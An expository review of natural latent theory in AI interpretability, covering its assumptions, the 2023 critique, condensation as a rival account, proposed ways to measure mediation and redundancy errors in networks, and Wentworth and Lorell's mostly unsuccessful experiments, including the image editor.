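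The second assumption, that the agents make identical predictions, is harder to meet. Trained networks agree only approximately, and Wentworth showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that approximate agreement is not always enough. Suppose Alice and Bob are about to receive two files of a million bits each. Alice expects independent coin tosses in both. Bob expects the same, but gives a probability of 0.001 to the second file being a copy of the first. If Alice is right, Bob's log loss is only about 0.0014 bits higher than hers, so a test of prediction would barely distinguish them. Alice's natural latent is empty, because she thinks the files have nothing in common. Bob's consists of the shared contents if there was a copy, and otherwise the message "no copy". Either file determines Bob's latent to within about 0.011 bits, yet it contains 1,000 bits on average,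 none of which can be worked out from Alice's.

A commenter on the post doubted that realistic agents, trained on somewhat different datasets, would differ in this particular way. The doubt seems fair for common events, which both agents will have seen often. Rare events are more worrying, because two networks can disagree greatly about them and still have almost the same average error. Wentworth and Lorell suggested avoiding the problem with a version of the theory based on the shortest programs that generate the data.

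The third assumption is that the agents split the observables in the same way. Language models may split the same text into different tokens, but a researcher can compare them on whole passages. The size of the parts also matters. One roll of a die gives little information about its bias, but 500 rolls give a lot, so the bias is a much better natural latent when 1,000 rolls are split into two halves than when each roll is a separate part.

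### The 2023 critique

The choice of variables was already one of the main objections in *Natural Abstractions*. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagined two particles on a line, either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. If the variables are the two positions, either one is enough to determine the shared sign. But physicists can equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and the distance does not determine the sign, so the sign is no longer encoded redundantly. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which gives a strongly preferred way of dividing the world. This works fairly well for photographs, where a patch corresponds to a region of space, but activations deep inside a network have no such layout.

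Their objection about infinite limits has received a better answer. The main result at the time was Wentworth's telephone theorem, about a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. The information that variables hold about the first never increases along the chain and cannot fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. The theorem describes the information that survives in that limit, but many useful abstractions don't survive that far. For example, a gear's rotational speed matters to somebody a few feet away but not in another galaxy. The 2025 theorems apply to as few as two observables at any distance and give the error in bits. They also have full proofs, whereas the claims about redundant information had only proof sketches in 2023. The 2025 theorems don't cover approximate agreement between the agents' predictions, as the two files show.

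Later work has not dealt with the objection about encoding, which resembles Wentworth's example of a system that encrypts its inputs. Chan, Lang and Jenner used a one-way permutation, a shuffling of values that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If a network stored only the shuffled version of a concept, the concept would still be translatable under the theorem, which guarantees that a function from Bob's latent variable to Alice's exists but not that anyone could compute it. The theorem therefore does not predict that a concept will be easy to read from a network, and a researcher who fails to find one with simple tools has not refuted it.

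Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that there were no selection theorems for shared abstractions, which would prove that training favours systems that have them. Wentworth and Lorell offer two plausible but informal reasons to expect networks to learn natural latents, neither of which is a proof about training. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it would suit a network that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it would suit a network that has to cope with missing or misleading individual inputs. A reviewer of the critique added that the theory needs to account for which abstractions a mind can learn from a realistic number of examples and amount of computation.

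The theorems also do not limit the size of a natural latent. Wentworth once called it "basically proven" that most physical systems have summaries much smaller than themselves. The critics objected that his theorems did not address size, and he conceded that he had been too excited. The 2025 conditions do not limit size either. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two copies of an encyclopedia, the entire text is an exact natural latent.

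The theorems also don't single out separate concepts. A network that tracked the sum and difference of a gear's rotational speed and temperature (in suitable units) would satisfy them just as well as one that tracked speed and temperature separately, although engineers wouldn't think in those terms. Wentworth had hoped to narrow down the form of abstractions through a link to exponential families, a standard class of probability distributions, but his proof was wrong.

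### A latent variable for every subset of dogs

Another objection is that a dataset may contain far too many natural latents. Suppose you randomly divide many dogs into two groups. The general properties of dogs, such as their usual number of legs, are then roughly a natural latent between the groups, because you can learn them from either group. But you could also split only the grey dogs that have three legs, or any other sizeable subset, and get a different latent each time. A thousand dogs have 2<sup>1,000</sup> subsets, and no network could learn a concept for each.

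The uniqueness result makes any two natural latents over the same observables equivalent, but it does not determine which observables a mind will compare. One answer is that a mind with limited memory should prefer latents that are natural over much larger parts of the world. For example, the properties of dogs in general help with far more animals than those of grey three-legged dogs. This rule of thumb is reasonable, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorems do not establish it. Without such a rule, two networks could both use only natural latents and still have few concepts in common, which would fit the useful abstraction hypothesis much better than the unique one.

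### Condensation as a rival account

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) treats concept formation as a problem of storing information. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with cases where all the information must be encoded. A follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance*, explains that condensation sorts information into pieces so that a typical question can be answered using only a few of them, whereas ordinary compression mixes the information together.

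For example, let *S*, *A* and *B* be independent strings of 10 random bits each, and let *X*₁ consist of *S* and *A*, and *X*₂ of *S* and *B*. Storing *X*₁ and *X*₂ separately takes 40 bits. Compressing them together into one block takes 30, but you may have to unpack the whole block to answer a question about *X*₁. Storing *S*, *A* and *B* as three separate notes also takes 30 bits, and you can recover *X*₁ by reading only the 20 bits in *S* and *A*. The note *S* is the natural latent between *X*₁ and *X*₂.

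The two accounts give different results when only some of the observables share information. If we add a third observable *X*₃ that is independent of the others, a natural latent over all three would have to be a function of *X*₃ as well as of *X*₁. It could then only be a constant, and a constant does not mediate between *X*₁ and *X*₂. The full set therefore has no natural latent, although the pair still has one. Condensation keeps the note *S* because it is useful for two of the three questions. Condensation can therefore represent partly shared concepts without anyone first choosing the right subset of observables.

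According to *Elementary Condensation*, condensation also implies convergence, since any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. The agents must still share a set of questions, much as Alice and Bob must split the observables in the same way. Evidence that trained networks share many concepts that are useful for some of their observables but cannot be recovered from all of them would favour condensation over a single natural latent for the whole set.

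## How to measure the natural latent conditions in a network

Mediation and redundancy both have errors in bits, so a researcher can in principle measure them for any variable she finds inside a network. She would go through five steps:

1. Choose the observables, such as patches of an image or passages of a text.
2. Choose a candidate for the latent variable Λ, such as the activation of one unit.
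3. Run many inputs through the network and estimate both errors.
4. Compare the errors with those of trivial candidates, such as a constant.
5. Change the candidate inside the network and see whether the output changes accordingly.

A researcher also has to decide which probabilities to use. A language model can generate text, so she can measure the errors under the model's own predictions, as the theorems require. With an image classifier, she has to use the probabilities of the dataset instead, and the errors then reflect the photographs as much as the network. Overall brightness might satisfy the conditions even in a network with random weights, because bright photographs tend to be bright all over. An untrained network of the same design is therefore a useful control.

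### A hidden bit in two patches

Suppose that a fair coin decides whether an image is all black or all white, and that each pixel then changes colour with probability 0.1. The observables are two patches, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the candidate latent is the coin toss. The toss mediates exactly because the pixels change colour independently. The redundancy error shrinks as the patches grow. A single pixel shows the original colour 90% of the time, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the toss. With nine pixels, the majority colour is wrong in fewer than one patch in 1,000, and the error falls to about 0.005 bits.

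The table compares the coin toss with three other candidates. All errors are in bits, and the redundancy error shown is for the patch with the larger error.

| Candidate | Mediation error, 1 pixel | Redundancy error, 1 pixel | Mediation error, 9 pixels | Redundancy error, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Constant | 0.320 | 0 | 0.991 | 0 |
| Copy of *X*₁ | 0 | 0.680 | 0 | 4.226 |
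| Majority colour of *X*₁ | 0 | 0.680 | 0.006 | 0.015 |

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen used the constant and the copy as baselines in their work on the theory, and both can be computed for any two observables. A constant leaves all the shared information *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂) unexplained, and a copy of *X*₁ has a redundancy error of *H*(*X*₁ | *X*₂). With one pixel per patch, the constant does better than the coin toss that caused the image. A researcher who accepted any error below 0.5 bits would accept the coin toss without noticing that the constant does better. With nine pixels per patch, the coin toss does much better than the constant. A network receives only the pixels, so it cannot compute the toss itself, but the majority colour of one patch is almost as good.

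In numerical searches over very small variables, Harwood and Gillen often found that the best candidate satisfying the strict definition was barely better than these baselines. Larger variables leave more room for improvement. In one commenter's example, with numbers added here, two 200-bit strings share their first 100 bits and are otherwise random. A constant and a copy of either string each have an error of 100 bits, while the shared 100 bits have no error.

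A network can also represent a variable that fails both conditions. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be independent fair bits, and let Λ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Either bit alone reveals nothing about Λ, so the redundancy error is 1 bit. Once Λ is known, each bit determines the other, so the mediation error is also 1 bit. Because the bits are independent, a constant would meet both conditions exactly. A researcher could easily find Λ in the activations of a network trained to compute it, but Λ would still be unnatural over these observables under the theory.

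### Choosing the observables

The same variable can pass or fail depending on how the researcher splits the data. Suppose each patch has two pixels. The first is random, and the second matches it if the coin landed heads and differs from it if tails. The toss is an exact natural latent over the two patches, but over the four separate pixels it has a redundancy error of 1 bit, because no single pixel reveals anything about it. Mediation also fails, because anyone who knows the toss can work out one pixel of a patch from the other. A commenter on a post by Wentworth and Lorell described the same problem with dogs. The state of one atom is compatible with a dog, a cat or an elephant, so only a large chunk of the animal can show which it is.

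The number of parts also affects the error. Wentworth's *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) includes a numerical check with 24 noisy readings of one quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's spread. Under the looser definition of redundancy, the error is 2.14 bits if each reading has to suffice alone, and 0.03 bits if any 23 of the 24 have to suffice. Splitting the readings into two groups of 12 gives an error of about 0.49 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend a few large chunks because their bounds on the error get worse as the number of observables grows.

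Image patches are useful because the split doesn't depend on the network. Patches that are far apart work better than neighbours, which also share edges and textures. For text, passages work better than single tokens, which carry too little information to identify a topic or an author.

A researcher can test whether a network stores a variable in several places by splitting its neurons into groups and examining each group. But the split is arbitrary, and some training methods switch off neurons at random, which encourages the network to store information redundantly regardless of how the world is structured. A positive result could therefore reflect the training method.

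A researcher could also use the activations of two whole networks on the same image as the observables. Redundancy then means she can work out the candidate from either network, which is close to what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. Mediation is harder to satisfy, because if both networks keep enough detail to reconstruct the image, the natural latent between them is the entire image, and a concept such as "dog" leaves most of what they share unexplained. Showing each network a different photograph of the same dog would reduce this problem.

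### Choosing a candidate

The most direct candidate for a natural latent is the output of a probe, a small model trained on labelled examples to read a concept from the activations. Researchers can use probes to test named human concepts, but not to find concepts they have no labels for. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but they are trained to produce features that are rarely active, and such features need not be natural latents.

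A learned bottleneck is closer to the theory. The researcher trains a network to predict one observable from another through a narrow layer, and uses that layer as the candidate. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it should be what fits through the narrowest layer that still allows good predictions. But she is then studying a network built for the test. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests another training target, which is probably easier to compute than the two conditions. The network would maximise the sum of the information Λ gives about each observable while keeping the entropy of Λ low.

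Resampling needs no candidate from inside the network. The researcher replaces each observable with a fresh sample drawn from its distribution given all the others, and uses the set of new samples as Λ. This preserves the information the observables share and removes their independent noise. Wentworth proved that if there is a good natural latent over three or more observables, the resampled set is one too, with errors larger by at most a fixed factor. A poor score therefore rules out any good natural latent. For the 24 readings, the proof implies that any exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits, if each reading has to suffice alone. But the method requires an accurate model of each observable given the rest, which is hard to get for photographs.

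In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell proposed searching datasets for sets of three variables in which each mediates between the other two. Any one of the three is then a natural latent over the others in the looser sense. One commenter's example was the temperature of a bathroom, a fogged mirror and goose pimples, which meets the condition only if the mirror and the skin react at about the same temperature. A researcher could run this check on many triples of neurons or features, since it involves only three small variables at a time, but she would have to exclude triples of independent variables, which pass trivially.

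### Estimating the errors

In the nine-pixel example, the errors can be calculated from known probabilities. In a real network, a researcher has to estimate the errors from samples, and counting how often each combination occurs quickly becomes inaccurate as the patches get larger. Suppose the patches have 100 pixels each and she has 1,000 images. Almost certainly, no patch appears twice. Within the 500 or so images where the coin landed heads, each left patch therefore occurs with only one right patch, as if one patch determined the other. Counting gives a mediation error of about 9 bits, although the true value is zero.

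More refined methods also struggle. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) examines a method that trains a classifier to tell samples of two distributions apart, then uses its outputs to estimate the ratio between their probabilities. With a limited number of samples, the method failed beyond about eight dimensions, while the activations of a single layer often have thousands.

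Researchers often simplify the problem by measuring the mutual information between many activations and one simple variable. *Learning ABCs* (Murphy, 2022) did this for a network that described pictures of simple shapes with 64 numbers. Murphy trained a second network on pairs, each made up of the 64 numbers and one known property of a picture. It learned to score true pairs high and shuffled pairs low, and these scores provide an estimate of the mutual information.

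In theory, an estimate of this kind is a lower bound, because the second network may miss part of the dependence. This is risky when testing mediation, because missing some of the dependence makes the candidate look better than it is. To test redundancy, a researcher would train a model to predict Λ from one patch. The model's average log loss on new images is at least *H*(Λ | *X*ᵢ), so a weak model makes the candidate look worse than it is. A low redundancy error is therefore more trustworthy than a low mediation error.

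Continuous variables cause a separate problem because their entropy depends on how finely the researcher rounds them. After 1,000 flips of a roughly fair coin, the remaining uncertainty in its bias is about 2.7 bits if the bias is rounded to two decimal places and 6.0 bits if it is rounded to three. Each further decimal place adds 3.3 bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore claims only that many rolls of a die determine its bias "to reasonable precision". A comment on *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) suggests keeping only the first binary digit of a coin's bias, which shows whether the bias is above or below ½. For Carol's coin, this digit, like the median, leaves most of the shared information unexplained.

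Activations make the problem worse, because a network computes them from the whole input. At full precision, one unit may take a different value for almost every image in the dataset. Knowing the value then identifies the image and leaves no uncertainty about its patches. Such a unit satisfies the mediation condition without representing anything in particular, and it badly fails the redundancy condition. The researcher has to round the activation or add noise to it, and the result depends on the amount of rounding or noise.

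The looser definition avoids part of this problem. It measures redundancy as *I*(Λ; *X*₁ | *X*₂), and likewise with the observables swapped, so random digits in Λ that are unrelated to the observables don't count against it. Harwood and Gillen had found the flaw in the first proof linking this definition to the strict one. *Redux* (August 2026) gives a new proof for two observables with finitely many possible values. Lorell produced the proof with language models and checked it in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. By the theorem, some latent variable meets the strict definition with total errors at most 1,771 times those of the best latent variable under the looser definition.

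Commenters have since reported a proof that lowers the factor to 96, and another that it cannot be less than 1.948. If a candidate has a total error of 0.001 bits under the looser definition, a factor of 1,771 means the strict errors could total 1.8 bits, which is too large for finding a hidden bit. With a factor of 96, they total less than 0.1 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is around 2. The proof doesn't show how to construct the strict latent variable, so the researcher still has to find it.

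### Checking that the network uses the candidate

A probe may compute something that the network does not. If a layer stores two bits separately, a flexible enough probe can compute their exclusive-or, even if no later layer does. Simpler probes reduce this risk. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem by Sutter and colleagues showing that a researcher with enough freedom in matching activations to an algorithm's variables can find any suitable algorithm in a network. The paper tentatively counts such a match as a real implementation, but says a good explanation should also hold for new versions of the task. A researcher can apply this standard by fitting a probe to one kind of image and testing it on another.

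She can also intervene on the network, most commonly by activation patching, which replaces some activations with those the network computed for a different input. In the coin example, she would take a network trained to predict the second patch from the first, show it a black patch, and insert the activations that represent white. If the network uses this variable, it should predict a mostly white patch.

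The results need careful interpretation. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual measure of a component's effect also includes interactions, or how much the effect depends on the state of other components. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found that activations in language models are robust to small perturbations. A small change to the candidate may therefore have no visible effect even if the network uses the candidate.

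A larger change to the network may also have no visible effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer in a language model, a later layer appears to take over its function. Natural latents are especially prone to this kind of repair, because a network that loses a latent in one place can often recompute it from another part of the input. Researchers may have to change all the copies of the latent at once to see any effect.

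### Two proposals for testing networks

Wentworth once thought the main use of the theory would be to calculate natural latents from scratch. In a discussion of the resampling method, he said he now expected researchers to find some internal signal by any method, then check whether it meets the conditions over some choice of variables. A crude search does no harm if the check is sound. But a researcher who tries thousands of signals will find some that pass by luck, so she needs fresh data for the final check. If none pass, her search may have missed the right one. When a commenter asked whether the checks would be statistical or would rely on knowing how the network works, Wentworth called this a big open question.

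A commenter on an earlier post by Wentworth proposed training a network to find the latent variable directly. The inputs would come from a system that people already understand, such as cat pictures or the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that physicists use to study magnetism. The network would output Λ, and training would penalise any remaining dependence between the inputs once Λ is known, plus the amount of information in Λ. With two observables, it would minimise

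*I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) + *β* × *I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; Λ),

where *β* sets the weight of the second penalty. The researcher would then compare the result with what other networks and human scientists use for the same system.

The results depend heavily on the choice of *β*. If *β* is 1, a constant does at least as well as any other output, whatever the data. For the nine-pixel patches, the constant scores 0.991 and the majority colour 1.006, where lower is better. Reducing *β* to 0.5 leaves the constant's score unchanged but lowers the majority colour's to 0.506. If *β* is close to zero, the network can copy an entire patch with almost no penalty. A well-chosen *β* should lead to a natural latent if one exists, but the network will output something even if none does. The scheme doesn't measure redundancy, so the researcher has to measure it separately to tell the difference.

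The commenter also suggested training a second network to do tasks such as labelling images, using only Λ as input, and comparing its performance with that of an ordinary network trained on the same tasks. If the hypothesis holds strongly, the two should score about the same. But similar scores would be weak evidence, since two networks can perform equally well with different internal variables. The commenter expected the ordinary network to need training on several tasks, because a single task might not require all the abstractions in the system.

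Nobody seems to have published a complete run of either proposal on a network trained on real-world data, although Wentworth's image-editor project is related to the first. The work closest to the second is *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), which recovers high-level variables from the activations of a small network that had learned a divisibility task, without anyone proposing the variables beforehand. One recovered variable matched an expected concept with an average correlation of 0.80. Two others had weaker matches, at 0.55 and 0.32, while control concepts reached at most 0.14. The method relies on different assumptions from the natural latent conditions, so these scores don't test Wentworth's theory. The weak matches are also hard to interpret, because the network may solve the problem in another way, for example with a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million.

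## Direct experiments on natural latents

Wentworth first ran experiments in a simulated world, where he could calculate the abstractions himself, and then moved on to neural networks. He has described most of this work only in short passages of his yearly plans and in replies to readers, often without figures, so the results are harder to judge than the theorems.

### A simulated world

For *Computing Natural Abstractions* (April 2021), Wentworth spread 50,000 points over a plane and linked them in a mesh. Each point's value was a weighted sum of the values at some neighbouring points plus random noise. He suggested picturing the system as a solid object whose parts push on one another elastically while heat jostles them.

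Wentworth picked two neighbourhoods that were far apart, with 109 and 129 points, and asked how many numbers from the first are relevant to the second. Because this world is linear and its noise is Gaussian, the covariances between the two neighbourhoods are enough to answer this. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds the weighted sums of the first neighbourhood's values that covary with the second, and ranks them by strength. The strongest scored about 599,000, the next 122 and the third 0.19. The rest were so much smaller that he attributed most of them to rounding errors. He concluded that he needed at most seven numbers, and probably only three.

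He then repeated the calculation with a third neighbourhood in place of the second. About three numbers were again enough, and two of them were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. The points along a neighbourhood's edge also screen its interior off from the rest of the world, so he checked whether the summary was just the edge. The summary did not grow when he enlarged the neighbourhood, although the edge did.

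This supports abstractability and the idea that the same summary is useful from different vantage points, but Wentworth designed the world himself. Low weights let noise wipe out all information over a distance, and high weights let one giant pattern dominate. He set the weights at the boundary between the two, which he expected to be the hardest case. When he linked the points at random, so that any two were only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers and matched less reliably.

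The count of three is also less certain than it looks, because covariance depends on how much the variables vary as well as how closely they are related. Two quantities that are always equal and have a standard deviation of 0.01 have a covariance of only 0.0001, even though each determines the other. Rounding errors could therefore have hidden real information in some of the tiny scores.

Wentworth had planned to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating each small region as roughly linear. In his September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, after six months of work, he reported that this had failed. The state of a chaotic system moves far from its starting point before returning close to it. A linear approximation that is valid only near the starting point doesn't capture this movement, so it cannot show which information chaos destroys.

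Exact calculation was also infeasible. Describing how 100 patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on patches elsewhere, with ten possible states per patch, would require listing 10<sup>100</sup> probabilities for each state of the other patches. Wentworth went back to theory and developed the telephone theorem during those months. One reader of the update thought he had skipped some useful cases, since systems with feedback can be linear and need not be chaotic. Another asked what software and how much computing power he would use for the experiments. Wentworth said he would post that when the time came, because the code would take far less time than the theory.

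A third reader worried that anyone who builds both the simulated world and the observer might put human concepts into the result. Wentworth answered that information at a distance is a property of the world, like the conservation of energy, and that aliens with a very different physics would still have to respect it. The mesh experiment had no observer, so that part of the worry doesn't apply. But the experiment could not test human-compatibility, because nobody has everyday concepts for a random mesh.

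He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for realistic simulations by mid-2022, but according to *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), that "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, but the attempts basically did not work and he had not written them up. The Game of Life would have been a good test of human-compatibility because people who watch it readily pick out recurring shapes and name them, as with the "glider".

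### Handwritten digits

Wentworth's first tests on networks used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. He started with a classifier, which names the digit in each image, and tested an idea about how far a trained network's weights can change before its performance suffers. He found that a handful of images, the ones the network misclassified or barely got right, dominated all the effects, and that the phenomenon he had expected hardly mattered.

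The usual way of training classifiers probably explains this. Each image influences the weights roughly in proportion to the probability that the network still assigns to wrong answers. If the network is 99.9% sure of the right digit for one image and 50% sure for another, the second image has about 500 times as much influence. A reader suggested reweighting the images to correct for this. Wentworth thought something like that might work, but he soon moved on to another kind of network. The classifier test therefore provides almost no evidence about natural abstractions.

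The next experiment used generative networks, which turn a list of numbers into an image. Wentworth calculated how much each pixel changes when each input changes slightly, and again used singular value decomposition to find the ways the whole image can change. He took two networks trained on the same data, found inputs for which both produced nearly the same image, and compared the possible changes, which were roughly the same. For example, small input changes might make a 7 lean further to the right in both networks, but would not light up an isolated pixel in the corner in either.

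The experiment shows only a limited kind of convergence, because two networks that have learned what digits look like must allow the same small changes to a digit, however they compute them. Wentworth himself said the experiment revealed little about the internals of networks in general.

Wentworth's second check came closer to the natural latent conditions. He predicted that chunks of the image that do not touch would depend strongly on the same few combinations of inputs, and would be roughly independent once those were fixed. Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are independent inputs with a standard deviation of 1, and that the brightness of a left and a right chunk is

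*L* = 5*a* + 2*b*,  *R* = 4*a* + 3*c*.

The two chunks have a correlation of 0.74. Once *a* is known, *L* depends only on *b* and *R* only on *c*, so *a* mediates exactly. Redundancy holds only loosely, because estimates of *a* have a typical error of 0.37 from *L* alone and 0.6 from *R* alone. Real chunks contain many pixels, which can make such estimates more precise.

Wentworth reported that the prediction was basically correct. This is the nearest thing to a positive theory-level result from a trained network, but it is weak evidence. The complete list of inputs trivially mediates the dependence between chunks, so the interesting claim is that a few combinations are enough. He did not say how many there were or how much dependence remained, and he mentioned no comparison with an untrained network, whose chunks would also share inputs. He called the work rough heuristic testing and said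 he had not carefully derived the predictions from his theory.

The 2022 plan appears to refer to the same work when it says that calculating "local" natural abstractions in a generative image network "worked quite well". The method is local in that it describes only small changes around one image at a time. Turning a 3 into an 8 is a large change, so the concepts "3" and "8" may not show up in any of the small changes.

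### The image editor

After working out natural latents in late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell decided to build a product next, because users would tell them how well the theory worked and they could then improve it. They chose an image editor that would find natural latents inside a standard image-generation network and let users change them. Similar tools already existed, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better, so that users would feel they were directly changing the things in the picture.

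Wentworth and his collaborator worked on the editor for three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024. To save time, they took the easiest and crudest option at every step. They doubted this would be enough, but expected to learn something useful even if it failed. The editor did not work very well, and they got very little useful feedback from it. At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that they both considered the project a pretty major mistake.

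A reader asked Wentworth how this compared with the success he had reported in 2022. He replied that the degree of success was about the same, but that they had set a much higher standard. Earlier, he had been satisfied if anything in the image moved naturally, whereas the editor had to do things like move one person's head.

That task is harder for the theory as well as for the software. If a photograph of two people is divided into a fixed grid of patches, the position of one head is not redundant over the whole grid, because a patch of sky gives no information about where either head is. The position comes much closer to being a natural latent over the parts of that person, such as the hair, the eyes and the chin, because each of them roughly reveals where the head is. But the editor would have to find the person before it could choose those parts. A crude search over the whole image would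 more likely find the lighting or the colour balance, which nearly every patch reveals.

Wentworth and Lorell next spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. Engineers who simulate rivers or weather cannot track every small eddy, so they choose by hand which summary of each region to keep. A program that found the right summaries automatically could be faster and more accurate than existing simulators. It would also have given clearer feedback than an image editor, because a simulated flow can be compared with a real one, whereas users have to judge whether an edit feels natural. By the end of 2024 the project had produced nothing notable.

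They were then working on another project with an image-generation network, and Wentworth said he might write about the project later. *The Plan − 2025 Update* contains no results from it. Wentworth writes there that he and Lorell still published some work on natural latents in 2025, but their main focus had moved to finding the next piece of theory.

### Whether the editor tested the theory

The product could have failed for several reasons. Wentworth and Lorell's search was crude, so the variables they edited may not have been natural latents. The variables may have been natural latents over the wrong parts of the image. The network may have stored the same information elsewhere and undone the edits. Or the variables may have met both the mediation and redundancy conditions without matching anything a person would recognise. Only this last case would count against the theory. To tell the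 cases apart, Wentworth and Lorell would have had to measure each variable's mediation and redundancy errors before asking whether the edits looked natural. Wentworth doesn't mention measuring them in his account.

Success would also have been ambiguous, since people had already built similar editors without the theory. It would have supported the theory only if users preferred edits to natural latents over edits to variables chosen another way, and if that preference grew as the errors shrank.

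Wentworth's own explanation is a wide gap between theory and practice. In *The Plan* (2021), he had predicted that crossing this gap would take most of the work of understanding, and would be very hard only the first few times. He compared it to the field-effect transistor. Once the first one worked, engineers could invent other solid-state devices without changing the theory much. He also wrote that if a theory does not work in practice, "we're still confused". By that standard, the editor showed that the theory was incomplete, but not that it was false.

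This explanation is risky because it can excuse any number of failures. In the 2022 plan, Wentworth noted that his theory was advancing faster than he had expected and its application more slowly. The difference was still small, but he called it a potential red flag that the theory might be losing touch with reality. Two years later, a reader reminded him of the remark and worried that getting any good results on deep learning would be most of the difficulty, so theoretical results in other settings would not amount to much progress. Wentworth answered that applying the theory had been about as hard as he expected, and that he was more concerned that findings about today's networks would not apply to future ones.

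His critics think the theory itself is too simple. The commenter on the 2025 plan who compared him to the Aristotelians also complained that natural latents lump together individual objects, such as one rigid body, and kinds, such as "tree". This distinction came up with the editor, since the position of a particular head is a fact about one object, while the concept "head" applies to millions of photographs. A second commenter said that Wentworth and Lorell had come to understand some extremely simple cases a bit better, and compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on very many separate ideas.

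Critics argue that the editor failed because human concepts have far more structure than the two conditions describe. They may be right, but the failure is weak evidence, since a crude implementation of a correct theory would probably have failed too. The overall record supports them better. Between 2021 and 2025 the method worked in a linear world and, roughly, for small changes to handwritten digits, but it did not work in the Game of Life, in photographs or, so far, in fluids.

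One reader suggested trying fields that had already connected theory with experiments, such as computational biology and artificial life. Wentworth agreed that his tools should apply to biological systems, but said that artificial life was mostly interesting simulations with little general theory. This does not really answer the suggestion. Researchers already know many of the variables that matter in a well-studied cell or simulation, so it could be a useful test bed even without a theory of it.

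### Images or language models

Most research on network internals now uses language models, and Wentworth has called this focus a mistake. He is interested in networks only for what they reveal about patterns in the physical world. A photograph records light from physical objects, whereas a person has already turned the world into concepts before writing a sentence.

His example is a researcher who finds a statistical relation between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model. To learn anything about living dogs from it, she also needs an account of how words relate to animals, which is itself a difficult problem. If she studies an image network instead, she has to work out how it builds up a dog from lower-level patterns before she can study dogs. By the time she finds a relation between people and dogs, such as where they tend to stand, she knows much more about what the relation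 refers to.

Other researchers defended using language models in the discussion of the 2024 plan. One argued that the basic questions of the field, such as why networks become modular or how they correct errors in their own activations, probably have much the same answers whatever data the network is trained on. This commenter reasoned that internet text also reflects the structure of the world, so it should work as well as images, but granted that images might suit Wentworth's purpose better.

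A second argued that images are messy because they show a three-dimensional scene from one angle as a grid of coloured dots, while text is clean, rich in meaning and easy to match with concepts we understand. People reason with thoughts like "that is a chair", and in text the writer has already taken the step from raw visual detail to the concept of a chair. Wentworth replied that this step may be the main thing researchers need to understand, because it links what is inside the network to what is outside it.

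The participants also discussed model size. One had heard that more techniques work on large language models than on smaller ones, perhaps because capable models organise their activations better. Another doubted this and thought, with low confidence, that larger models are harder to interpret. A third expected the best results from models of moderate ability, because those weaker than GPT-2, a language model from 2019, hardly think like people, and very wide ones have room for exponentially more features. Someone else proposed very large image networks as a compromise, but noted that they might be too expensive.

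Language models and image networks each have an advantage for testing natural latents that the discussion did not mention. A language model outputs its own probabilities, which makes the two errors easier to estimate. But people wrote its training text, so it may have learned the concept "dog" because writers use the word, even if nothing about dogs makes the concept natural. Finding the concept in an image network trained without captions would be better evidence that it comes from the world, because that network had no words to learn from. People still influence the network's training data, though, since they choose what to photograph and tend to put the dog in the middle of the picture.

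### Experiments by other researchers

Three searches of arXiv and two of the wider web, covering work up to October 2026, found no paper by anyone else that estimates both conditions on a trained network. The searches did not separately cover theses or fellowship projects, so unpublished student work may exist. Several papers they found measure something called mediation or redundancy, but use the words in a different sense.

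In research on the internals of networks, "mediation" usually means causal mediation, in which the input affects the output through a component. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys this work and compares candidate mediators, from single neurons to directions and whole layers. If switching off a unit that responds to fur stops a network from answering "dog" for a photograph, the unit is a causal mediator. To satisfy the mediation condition for a natural latent, it would also have to account for everything that different patches of the photograph have in common, including the lighting.

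*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a typical experiment of this kind on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, the researchers amplified eight filters associated with the second class, at three different strengths. The network switched its answer to the second class in 76.3% of the 270 trials, compared with 6.7% when they amplified eight random filters. This shows that the filters influence the answer, but the researchers did not measure whether the filters make parts of the photograph independent of one another, which is what the natural latent theory is about.

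"Redundancy" often means that components overlap in their effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that switching off three features together had, on average, only about 59% of the sum of their separate effects. This result concerns copies inside the network. A variable could have many such copies and still fail the redundancy condition, because the network might need the whole input to compute it.

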